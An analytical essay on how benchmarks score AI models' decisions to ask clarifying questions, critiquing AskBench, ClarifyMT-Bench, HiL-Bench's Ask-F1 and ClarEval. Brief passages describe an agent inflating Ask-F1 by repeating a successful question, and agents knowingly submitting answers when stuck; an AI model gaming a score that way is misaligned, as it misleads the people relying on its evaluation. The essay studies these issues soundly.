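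Some researchers plot precision against recall instead, which changes the baseline. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that this curve always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision of π, which is where the constant asker sits. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) gives π, the share of positives, as the baseline for the area under the curve, compared with 0.5 for AUROC. An area of 0.6 would therefore be a good result on the invented test but a terrible one on IN3.

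If a system only decides yes or no, its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at a point, and the area under them, the AUROC, equals its balanced accuracy. For systems that produce a number, AUROC has a serious limitation because it measures how well they rank requests, not what they decide. For example, a model that gives every ambiguous request a probability of 0.2 and every clear one 0.1, but asks only when the probability is above 0.5, never asks and still gets a perfect AUROC of 1.

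Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show what share of a system's questions are needless in use. Suppose 5% of a user's requests are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the selective agent asks on 40 of the 50 ambiguous ones and 95 of the 950 clear ones, so about 70% of its questions are needless, despite its balanced accuracy of 0.85. Precision would show this, but only if π in the test matched π in use. A benchmark that publishes both rates lets readers calculate the share of needless questions for their own mix of requests.

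### A published F1, rebuilt from its counts

Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested an untrained model on 1,701 clear and 782 ambiguous shopping requests. The model asked needlessly on 51.9% of the clear requests (883). It failed to ask on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones (578) and asked on the other 204. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 204/(2 × 204 + 883 + 578) = 0.218, matching the published figure. A model that always asked would score more than twice as high, at 2 × 782/(2 × 782 + 1,701) = 0.479.

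An F1 of 0.218 understates the problem, because the model asked twice as often on clear requests (51.9%) as on ambiguous ones (26.1%). Its balanced accuracy is 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Most of its "questions" were polite offers of help, which customers with clear requests probably get more often.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy also prompted the same model to reason about the ambiguity before choosing whether to ask. F1 rose from 0.218 to 0.471, but the gain came mostly from asking more often rather than from better judgment about when to ask. The model asked on 83.5% of the ambiguous requests and 78.6% of the clear ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.52, and its F1 was just below that of always asking.

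The policy that asked only when the model's confidence in its best candidate was below 0.6 never asked on a clear request but missed 40.2% of the ambiguous ones. Its F1 was 0.749 and its balanced accuracy was 0.80. Both scores reflect real selectivity here, but the game makes this fairly easy because a clear request comes with only one candidate object, and the trained models learned to ask on almost exactly the right requests.

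F1 also doesn't measure how many questions a system asks on one item. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's policy of asking exactly once on every item had an F1 of 0.479. Another policy, which always began with a question and kept asking until it was confident, had the same F1 but averaged 1.29 questions per request.

### Reporting the two rates separately

Reporting the two error rates side by side is the simplest protection against both constant policies, always asking and never asking. *CLARA* (2026), a system for answering questions about cancer genomics data, reports both. Its critical error rate is the share of queries with interpretation-sensitive results that the system answered directly when it should have asked for clarification. Its unnecessary clarification rate is the share of queries with stable results on which the system asked anyway. One of the baselines never asks, so by definition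 it has a critical error rate of 100% and an unnecessary clarification rate of 0%. Always asking would reverse the two rates.

Each error rate should be divided by the number of items where that error was possible. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* reports two error rates for an assistant's use of its memory and openly states that it divides wrongful uses by all 70 test items, but missed uses by only the 18 items where using the memory was right. Measured the first way, the constant asker's over-asking rate on the invented test would be 70/100 instead of 70/70, and the worst possible over-asker would appear to be right 30% of the time.

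*When and What to Ask* introduces AskBench, which turns 800 exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning into conversations. In one half, called AskMind, a language model has removed details that the answer depends on or made them vague. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" In the other half, AskOverconfidence, the question is complete but contains confident false claims, such as a wrong account of how a drug works, which the tested model should correct. Each item has a list of checkpoints, which are the missing details or false claims that the tested model must deal with. A second language model plays the user, decides whether each reply is a question or an answer, and marks the final answer. The tested model normally has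 three turns and must answer on the last.

Besides answer accuracy, AskBench has two measures of asking. Coverage is the share of final answers that the model gave only after resolving every checkpoint. The redundant-question rate is the share of items on which the model asked at least one unnecessary question after resolving them all. Together, these measures can't distinguish a model that always guesses from one that asks irrelevant questions until its last turn. Both models score 0 on both measures, because questions count as redundant only after every checkpoint is resolved, and neither model gets that far. And since every AskMind item is incomplete, the benchmark can't show whether a model would ask about a complete request.

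The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on questions with missing details and one on questions with false claims. They used IN3 to score whether a model asked for clarification. Ask is the share of vague tasks on which the model asks at least one question, and Dir is the share of clear tasks on which it responds without asking.

| Model | AskMind answer accuracy | Coverage | Redundant questions | IN3 Ask | IN3 Dir | Mean of Ask and Dir |
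|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.567 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.118 | 1.000 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.177 | 1.000 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.332 | 0.214 | 0.003 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, trained on missing details | 0.615 | 0.679 | 0.030 | 0.941 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, trained on false claims | 0.617 | 0.807 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.75 |

After training, both copies answered far more AskMind questions correctly and overtook Gemini. Gemini got 57% right but resolved all the checkpoints in only 12% of its conversations, so it must often have guessed well. Ask also rose, from 0.647 to 0.941 and 1.000. But Dir fell from 1.000 to 0.625 and 0.500, which means the trained copies asked needless questions on 37.5% and 50% of the clear tasks. The mean of Ask and Dir (the balanced accuracy) fell as well. Ask alone can't distinguish the copy trained on false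 claims from a system that always asks, because both score 1.000.

The reward used in training probably explains the drop. During the information-gathering turns, the model received −2.0 for giving an answer, −0.8 for a question that targeted no checkpoint, 0.8 for one that targeted some and 1.0 for one that targeted all of them. On the last turn, it received 1.0 for a correct answer, −1.0 for a wrong one and −2.0 for still asking. Even an irrelevant question was therefore penalized less than an early answer. Every training request was deficient, so training included no case in which answering at once was right, and the model had little incentive to learn when not to ask.

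The researchers regard Dir as a secondary measure of efficiency, and describe the drop as a cautious tendency that developers can tune to the amount of interaction they can allow. That is reasonable for medical questions, but the drop still means that the training had more effect on how readily the model asks than on how well it tells vague tasks from clear ones.

But the evidence for the drop is weak. Every published Ask value is a multiple of 1/17 and every Dir value a multiple of 1/8, so the test probably used only 17 vague and 8 clear tasks. The fall from 1.000 to 0.625 would then come from three tasks. *CLARA* reports exact 95% confidence intervals for its rates, and the same method gives a range of 24% to 91% for five successes out of eight. The drop could still be real, since both trained copies show it here and in a stricter version of the test that allows only one round of questions,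 where their Dir values are 0.500 and 0.625.

If those counts are right, the choice of score also changes which model ranks higher. The untrained model asked on 11 of 17 vague tasks and no clear ones, for an F1 of 0.79. The copy trained on missing details asked on 16 vague tasks and 3 clear ones, for an F1 of 0.89, although its balanced accuracy was lower than the untrained model's. The untrained model made no needless requests, yet its F1 is slightly below the 0.81 that a system would get by always asking.

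### Scoring each turn of a conversation

A user's reply may leave the request unclear, so the system has to decide again at every turn whether to ask. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) labels each turn of a conversation "clarify" or "answer" and reports the share of turns on which the model's choice matched the label. The prompt makes this choice explicit by telling the model to begin every reply with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is".

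The benchmark has 1,020 ambiguous opening requests, each continued by six kinds of simulated user, which makes 6,120 conversations. For example, a user asks for a plan for a three-day trip, and the assistant asks where, when and on what budget. The model should then answer the precise user, who gives all the details, and the refusing user, who says "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." It should ask again with the other four, who give a vague reply, change the subject, contradict themselves or state something false, such as that they want to see the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto.

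The ten tested models average between 57.9% and 77.1% on the decision after the user's first reply. For four of the six kinds of user, the right decision is to ask another question, so a model that always asked would score 66.7%, more than o3 and Qwen2.5-7B. The published averages look different when split by whether the right decision is to ask or to answer.

| Model | Published average | Right when a question was due | Right when an answer was due | Mean of the two rates |
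|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.1% | 88.4% | 54.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.7% | 73.6% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.4% | 92.8% | 31.6% | 62.2% |
| o3 | 64.2% | 68.2% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 44.5% | 84.8% | 64.6% |
| Constant asker | 66.7% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Constant guesser | 33.3% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest published average of the ten models, more than 14 points below Gemini's. Yet by the mean of the two rates, it is slightly better than Gemini, which kept asking 85% of the users who had refused to say more. The published average favors Gemini over Qwen2.5-7B because users who call for a question outnumber the others two to one.

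In Luo and colleagues' evaluation, every opening request is ambiguous, so the only possible error on that turn is under-asking. The models were right between 53.4% and 89.4% of the time, and a system that always asked would have been right every time. After the user's first reply, eight of the ten models did worse when they should have answered than when they should have asked, so over-asking was the more common fault. The opening-turn results therefore fit the paper's conclusion that the models consistently ask too little, but the later results don't fit its claim that they do so increasingly as a conversation goes on.

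The evidence for a decline over the conversation is also doubtful. The published accuracies fall sharply from the first turn to the second, for example from 53.4% to 38.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. But 38.0% is almost exactly 53.4% multiplied by 71.2%, the model's average in the results by kind of user, and the same multiplication works to within about a percentage point for all ten models. Apparently a conversation counts as correct at the second turn only if the model was also right at the first. The figure would then fall even if the second decision were easier, and for Llama 3.1 8B it seems to have been considerably easier.

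The researchers also built ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision among several prompted steps and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 57.9% to 88.0%. One step guesses which of the six kinds of user the model is talking to. The kind of user determines the correct action in this benchmark, so a good guess practically reveals the label. Without that step the average was 81.5%, so most of the gain came from the other steps, but some of the gain may not carry over to users who don't fit one of the six types.

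### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

The scores discussed so far apply to what a system does. It is much easier to give a model a list of requests and have it say which are ambiguous. Su and Cardie tested whether these judgments predict when the model asks, using 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous AmbigQA questions. They had ten models judge whether each question was ambiguous. They also gave the models the same questions to answer and recorded whether the models asked anything.

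GPT-4o called 80.3% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous. When it had to answer the same questions, it asked for clarification on 0.5% of them, or about 3 out of 575. GPT-4.1 recognized 75.5% and asked on 0.3%. The gap is so large that a score for recognizing ambiguity clearly can't replace a score for asking, though these models are old and current ones may well behave differently.

Su and Cardie describe this as models knowing that a question is ambiguous and not showing it. Their figures are stronger evidence that models don't show it than that models know it. GPT-4o also called 61.9% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, so its balanced accuracy is only 0.59. Across the ten models, balanced accuracy ranges from 0.51 to 0.62, not far above chance. GPT-4o's F1 for recognizing ambiguity works out at 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 for calling every question ambiguous.

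Some of those false alarms could be real ambiguities that the annotators missed, but most probably aren't. Su and Cardie also showed the models 2,460 questions rewritten to spell out one reading of an ambiguous original, and GPT-4o called 65.4% of these ambiguous too. It therefore has a general tendency to call questions ambiguous when asked whether they are, and that tendency disappears when it is asked to answer them.

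The few models that asked weren't selective. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the unambiguous ones, and Qwen2.5-14B asked on 1.9% and 2.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked more often on the ambiguous questions, as it should (2.3% against 0.2%), but errors by the judge could easily account for differences of this size.

A system can even get better at recognizing ambiguity while asking less often. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, GPT-4o called fewer questions ambiguous, whether or not they were, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.63. In the answering setting, the same passages reduced the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification from 0.5% to zero.

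## Scoring each question against a list of missing facts

An item-level score works for a question about a moon landing, where one reply usually supplies the missing fact. But a programming task may lack four unrelated facts, and an agent that asks about only one will still build the wrong thing. A question-level score also counts the three facts the agent missed.

The most thorough benchmark of this kind is HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describes its 300 tasks, half of them coding tasks in large codebases and half questions that the agent must answer by querying a database. The tasks contain 1,131 blockers, which are gaps or contradictions that the agent has to resolve before it can do the task correctly.

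### What counts as a blocker

The tasks come from two older benchmarks with complete instructions. Annotators edited each task until it contained three to five blockers. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as how short a stop must be in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

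Every blocker must meet seven criteria:

- Realism: the gap could plausibly occur in real engineering or data work.
- Criticality: a solution that ignores the gap would be wrong or unusable, not just in need of polish.
- Objectivity: the gap has one exact resolution, such as a particular separator character.
- Vast search space: the agent can't find the resolution by guessing or by trying the options. A missing color code qualifies. A missing number of retries doesn't, because an experienced developer would guess three.
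- Independence: the answer to one blocker doesn't give away another.
- No contamination: the resolution appears nowhere in the files or data that the agent can read.
- Non-contrivance: the gap grows out of the existing task and isn't an extra requirement that no engineer would think of.

Two automated checks follow, similar to the trial runs that Pu and colleagues used to label their shortened tasks. The necessity check removes tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. Reference models attempt each task without being able to ask questions, and they must pass no more than 5% of the time. The sufficiency check removes tasks that are too hard even with all the missing facts. The models receive those facts, and at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time.

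Both checks have limits. The necessity check withholds all the facts at once, so it doesn't show that each blocker matters by itself. An agent that resolves three blockers and guesses the fourth might still pass. Human reviewers, who went over each task five or six times, had to judge whether each blocker was necessary. The sufficiency check needs only one capable model to succeed. With all the facts supplied, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85% of the coding tasks, but the other three models in the main experiment solved only 67% to 69%, so they would probably have failed about a third of the coding tasks whatever they asked.

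Many of the blockers in HiL-Bench appear only once the agent has started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the databases and run queries, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that reads the request carefully and asks all its questions at the start would therefore do badly, which makes the benchmark different from tests built on one-line questions.

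### How Ask-F1 works

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the registered blockers and with sample phrasings for each blocker. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored resolution. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that the tool judged relevant, and recall is the share of blockers that at least one relevant question resolved. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean. It differs from the item-level F1, which counts whole requests. If an agent asks n questions on a task with k blockers and h of them each resolve a different blocker, precision is h/n, recall is h/k, and Ask-F1 is 2h/(n + k).

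Trinh and colleagues illustrate the penalty for excessive questions with an agent that faces five blockers, asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 8/55, or 14.5%. Ask-F1 clearly penalizes this agent, but some examples on a task with four blockers make it less clear that the score treats more ordinary behavior sensibly.

| Behavior on a four-blocker task | Questions | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Can the task succeed? |
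|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | No |
| Asks "Could you clarify?" ten times | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Resolves one blocker | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |
| Resolves all four, with many misses | 16 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Resolves two blockers | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |
| Resolves all four, with some misses | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Resolves all four, with no misses | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

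The first two rows show the strength of the design. The constant guesser scores zero, and so does a constant asker that repeats one vague question, because the judge rejects questions that don't identify a particular missing fact. An item-level F1 would give that asker a perfect score on this benchmark, since every task needs a question.

The formula's weakness shows in the middle rows, where asking too little and asking too much get the same score. An agent that asks one good question and then builds the wrong thing scores 0.40, about the average for the leading models in the paper. An agent that asks 16 questions, resolves everything and can finish the job also scores 0.40. Likewise, an agent that finds half the blockers with perfect precision scores 0.67, the same as one that finds them all but asks twice as many questions as needed. Some users would rather answer four extra questions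 than receive a wrong result, and others might not, but the formula treats the two as equal without evidence of how much harm either one does. A measure like AskBench's coverage, which gives credit only when the model has resolved every checkpoint, would separate them.

The formula also determines when another question is worth asking. If the next question has a probability p of resolving a new blocker, asking it changes the expected score from 2h/(n + k) to 2(h + p)/(n + k + 1). The expected score improves when p is greater than h/(n + k), which is half the current Ask-F1. Lipton and colleagues proved the same rule for item-level F1. An agent with a score of 0.40 gains from any question with more than a 20% chance of success, while an agent with 0.90 needs a chance above 45%.

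### The judge behind the tool

The scores depend on how well the judge recognizes a good question. Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human annotators and found that 97% of the questions it accepted were valid (its precision) and that it accepted 91% of the valid ones (its recall).

The researchers write that they aimed for higher precision because rejecting a valid question undermines the benchmark, whereas accepting an irrelevant one only modestly inflates the scores. They seem right about which error is more harmful, but that is a reason to favor recall, which falls when a judge rejects valid questions. Their judge is therefore weaker on the error they consider more serious. As a safeguard, whenever the judge's recall on a task was below 80%, they added sample phrasings until it reached at least 85%.

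A 9% rejection rate adds up over several blockers. If a perfect agent asks exactly one valid question about each of four blockers, and the judge accepts each independently with a probability of 0.91, it accepts all four in only 69% of runs. At the minimum acceptance rate of 85%, that falls to 52%. In the remaining runs, the judge replies "irrelevant question" to at least one question about a fact the agent needs. The agent can rephrase and try again, but it has been told that the fact isn't important, and a human colleague would rarely mislead it this way.

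The judge also matches each question to at most one blocker. An agent that asks "How fast is a quick pit stop, and which countries count as the Middle East?" gets one answer, although most people would answer both parts. The rule stops an agent from collecting every answer with one question. But an agent that notices all four gaps and asks about them all in one message scores 0.40, the same as an agent that notices and asks about only one.

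Precision also depends on the list of blockers. If an agent asks about something the annotators left open but didn't list, such as the number of retries, the question counts as a miss. Sometimes that is fair, because the agent should have assumed a sensible default. In other cases, the agent may have found a real ambiguity that the annotators overlooked.

### Results by model and domain

The main experiment ran four models with the same basic agent software and compared their success rates when they were given all the facts and when they had to ask. The success rate is pass@3, the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

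| Model | Success, all facts supplied | Success, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding tasks | | | | | |
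| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model lost more than half of its successes on both kinds of task. The two GPT models mostly under-asked. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task but needed about four. Gemini averaged 6.6 and found most of the blockers, but nearly two thirds of its questions were not about a blocker. Opus had the best balance on the database tasks but the worst precision on the coding tasks, where about a quarter of its questions were about a blocker.

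Modest recall leads to a low success rate because the agent has to find every blocker. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all of them in 13% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 34% of tasks. Gemini and Opus had recalls of about 60% on the database tasks and solved 35% and 39% of them, so missed blockers can account for nearly the whole fall in success rate. GPT-5.4 solved 17% with a recall of 23%, although the same calculation gives a success rate below 1%. Its good questions may have been concentrated in a few tasks, or it may have passed some tasks without resolving every blocker.

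Ask-F1 can't show whether an agent that failed to ask had missed the gap or had noticed it and carried on. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause and concluded that Claude stands out for recognizing that it is stuck and submitting an answer anyway. Among database failures where the agent had pursued the wrong goal or invented information, this happened in 45% of Claude's and about 20% of the other models'. But those runs had no ask_human tool, so Claude couldn't have asked. With the tool, which is the condition that matters for asking, the difference mostly disappeared. The proportions were 40% for Claude, 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 31% for Gemini and 29% for GPT-5.4, each based on only 20 to 35 failures.

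### When Ask-F1 and success disagree

On the coding tasks, Opus has the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest success rate. GPT-5.4 scores almost six points higher on Ask-F1 but solved only about 2 of the 150 tasks, compared with about 14 for Opus. Opus resolved more blockers, but its Ask-F1 is lower because of the questions it asked that didn't resolve any. Someone who wants finished work would choose Opus based on success rate, while someone who wants fewer interruptions would choose GPT-5.4 based on precision. Ask-F1 mixes these two considerations, so the first person would choose the wrong model by relying on it.

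GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are another such pair. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, gives combined results for seven models in the version on Scale's website. GLM solved 21% of all tasks and Gemini 20%, but GLM's Ask-F1 is 30% and Gemini's is 43%. The benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, explains that GLM asks fewer questions but uses the answers more efficiently to finish tasks.

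The first part of this explanation is inconsistent with the published numbers, which imply that GLM asked more questions than Gemini, not fewer. GLM resolved 42% of 1,131 blockers, or about 475, and only 23% of its questions were relevant, so it must have asked around 2,070 questions, or almost seven per task. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 4.6 per task, which matches the number the paper reports. GLM's recall was only six points lower than Gemini's, which is why their success rates are similar, and its Ask-F1 is lower mainly because of needless questions. GLM may also have made better use of the answers on the coding tasks, where it solved 9% to Gemini's 5%, but that is a difference of only about six tasks.

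The comparison also depends on how the scores are averaged over tasks. Every Ask-F1 in the main results is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall shown beside it, up to rounding. The researchers appear to have added up all questions and all blockers before computing the combined scores. The simple average of Gemini's two precisions is 41.6%, but weighting them by the number of questions in each domain gives the published figure of 39%. The paper's text reports average Ask-F1 scores of 40.5% for the database tasks and 37.4% for the coding tasks, but the scores in the table average 39.1% and 35.0%.

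Adding up the counts across tasks avoids the problem that precision is undefined on any task where the agent asks nothing. An agent might stay silent on half of the four-blocker tasks and ask four perfect questions on each of the others. For every pair of tasks, it resolves four of eight blockers with four questions, so its pooled Ask-F1 is 8/12, or 0.67. Averaging per-task scores, with silence scored as zero, would give the same agent 0.50. Published Ask-F1 scores are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state which method they used.

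An agent can raise its Ask-F1 by repeating a question that has already succeeded, because precision counts every relevant question, including repeats. Suppose an agent asks four questions on a task with four blockers, and one resolves a blocker while the other three are irrelevant. Its Ask-F1 is 0.25. If it then asks the successful question 12 more times, its precision rises to 13/16 and its Ask-F1 to 0.38, although it has learned nothing new. The tested models didn't benefit from this. Gemini asked about 1.28 relevant questions per coding task and resolved about 1.29 blockers, so almost every relevant question resolved a new blocker. An agent trained to maximize the score might learn to repeat questions, and a benchmark can prevent this by counting repeats as irrelevant.

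The models in these experiments are no longer the best. An older copy of the leaderboard has Claude Opus 4.7 in first place at 27.67%. A newer one from Scale Labs lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.89% and GPT 6 Astra at 65.32%. These are almost certainly success rates, since the older copy ranks by pass@3 and 79.67% corresponds to 239 of 300 tasks. If so, the leading model now solves about as many tasks with missing facts as the spring models solved with all the facts supplied. But a success rate doesn't measure precision, so the improvement could have come from better questions or just from more of them.

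### Training on the score

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward. Because Ask-F1 arrives only at the end, they considered it too sparse a signal and split it into two parts. The model received +0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and −0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or asked about a blocker it had already resolved. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found, from 0 to 1.

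If a fraction p of the model's questions hit, the first part of the reward averages 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), or 0.4p − 0.1, per question, so asking raises the reward when more than a quarter of the questions hit. The final reward lowers that threshold. On a four-blocker task, it adds 0.25 for each new blocker, which brings the total for a hit to 0.55. A question then raises the expected reward if its chance of hitting is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A model trained this way should keep asking until roughly six out of seven questions miss.

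The reward breaks one of the ties in Ask-F1. An agent that resolves two of four blockers with two questions gets 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, while one that resolves all four with eight questions gets 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.8. Both have an Ask-F1 of 0.67, but the reward is higher for the agent that can finish the task. The agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers still gets a low score, −2.6. The reward is therefore arguably a better score than Ask-F1, which it was meant to approximate.

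The model receives the final reward only if it has found at least one blocker, but this condition has no effect because a model that finds none has a share of zero anyway. The researchers say the condition prevents policies that never ask. However, a silent model's total reward is 0 with or without it, which is higher than the total for a model whose questions nearly all miss.

Training used 120 tasks in each domain, and the researchers tested the results on 30 others.

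| Domain | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding tasks | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Precision and recall both improved. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa, though by less than a model trained on the kind of task being tested. Trinh and colleagues take this transfer as their strongest evidence that asking for help is a general skill. In announcing *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) go further and call the gap "a training problem, not a capability problem".

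The gains in Ask-F1 are large, and the transfer between domains makes it unlikely that the model just memorized which database terms tend to be undefined. The gains in success are less certain, because with 30 test tasks, a rise of 13 points is about four tasks and a rise of 6 points is about two. A simpler explanation for the transfer is that the model may have learned a general habit of asking more specific questions. That would help on every task, since the untrained model found very few blockers and each task in both domains contains at least three. To find out whether the model had learned when to ask, the researchers would have needed to include some test tasks where it shouldn't ask anything.

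### Tasks that need no question

HiL-Bench has no tasks where the request is already complete, so its precision measures over-asking only within tasks that have blockers. An agent with a perfect Ask-F1 could still interrupt users with needless questions when their requests are complete.

A follow-up experiment shows that this problem occurs in practice. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks under different instructions. The standard instruction let an agent skip a question if it believed the codebase contained the answer. A stricter version said that implicit answers from the codebase were not good enough, that the agent "MUST ask", and that it would fail the task if it didn't. Under the stricter version, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and its success rate rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code,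 Anthropic's equivalent, asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt, and its success rate reached 12%.

On this benchmark, the stricter instruction clearly improves Codex, because 4.7 questions is close to the average number of blockers. In ordinary use, it would probably lead to several needless questions on requests that a competent programmer could complete from the code alone, because it forbids the agent to infer anything the user didn't spell out. Neither the success rate nor Ask-F1 would record these questions, so choosing instructions by their HiL-Bench results would favor an agent that always asks.

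The test lacks clear items, but adding them would take little work because the researchers already ran every task with all the facts supplied. If they had also given the agents the ask_human tool in those runs and counted the questions, each complete task would have served as a clear item. The formula could stay the same if the counts were pooled across clear and ambiguous items. Suppose the invented test's 30 ambiguous requests have four blockers each and its 70 clear requests have none. An agent that resolves all 120 blockers with 120 questions has an Ask-F1 of 1.0 on the ambiguous requests alone. If it also asks two needless questions on each clear request, it asks 260 questions in total, and its pooled Ask-F1 falls to 240/380, or 0.63.

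Kuhn and colleagues penalized over-asking in 2022 by reducing the credit for correct answers that followed a needless question, so Trinh and colleagues are wrong to write that no earlier metric penalized it. The 2022 penalty applied to clear requests, which HiL-Bench leaves out. HiL-Bench adds a penalty for each misdirected question in a long task with several gaps.

### Turns instead of questions in ClarEval

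*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), another benchmark for coding agents, measures efficiency by the length of the conversation. Li, Wu and Chang had GPT-4o write three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems, which gave 2,250 items. One version leaves out the goal, so that "return the sum of all even numbers" becomes "write a function to process them". Another leaves out constraints, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". Three engineers reviewed the items, and about 12% had to be rewritten or dropped.

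GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when given the clarified versions and 9% when it had to work from the ambiguous ones without asking, so the missing facts mattered a great deal. This gap serves the same purpose as HiL-Bench's two automated checks, but Li and colleagues report it for the whole set and didn't use it to filter individual items.

Three main measures score the conversation. Key question coverage is the share of the user's main intentions that the agent's questions cover. Missing premises recall is the share of the missing constraints that the agent has recovered by the end. Average turns to clarify is the average turn number at which each recovered constraint was first resolved, so lower is better. This average excludes constraints the agent never recovers, and it is undefined if the agent recovers none.

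| Measure | Does under-asking worsen it? | Does over-asking worsen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key question coverage | Yes | No |
| Missing premises recall | Yes | No |
| Average turns to clarify | No | Only if it delays a useful question |
| Ask-F1 in HiL-Bench | Yes | Yes, but only on tasks with blockers |

The formula for key question coverage doesn't include the number of questions, so an agent that asks 50 questions and covers everything gets full marks. Li and colleagues nevertheless say that the measure discourages excessive, low-quality questions. The first two measures are both forms of recall, and an agent can raise its score on either one by asking about everything it can think of.

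Average turns to clarify can reward under-asking. If a task has four missing constraints, an agent that asks about one in the first turn and then starts to code averages 1.0, the best possible score. An agent that recovers all four, one per turn, averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4, or 2.5. In the published results, CodeLlama-70B recovered only 39% of the missing constraints but has the fourth-best average of the 11 agents, at 1.60 turns. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% and ranks second to last, at 1.90.

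To deal with this, Li and colleagues combine the two numbers in a measure called efficiency-adjusted recall. Each recovered constraint counts for 1/log₂(t + 1), where t is the turn in which the agent recovered it, and each missed one counts for zero. A constraint is worth 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The hasty agent with one constraint out of four now gets 0.25 and the thorough one 0.64. This puts Opus (0.61) well ahead of CodeLlama (0.28), as it should. The published values are approximations, and they match the result of putting each agent's average turn into the formula. This understates the score of any agent whose useful questions are spread over several turns. For example, the thorough agent would get 0.55 instead of 0.64.

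The combined measure still ignores needless questions that share a turn with useful ones. ClarEval's own data suggest that agents ask many unproductive questions. To check their simulated user, Li and colleagues sampled 200 turns from two of the best agents, GPT5-Coder and Opus 4.1, and had GPT-4o judge whether each question asked for a fact on the list. It judged that 111 did not, because they were irrelevant, too vague or based on invented constraints. By that count, these agents' precision was about 45%, in the same range as the HiL-Bench models. GPT5-Coder nevertheless ranks first for efficiency.

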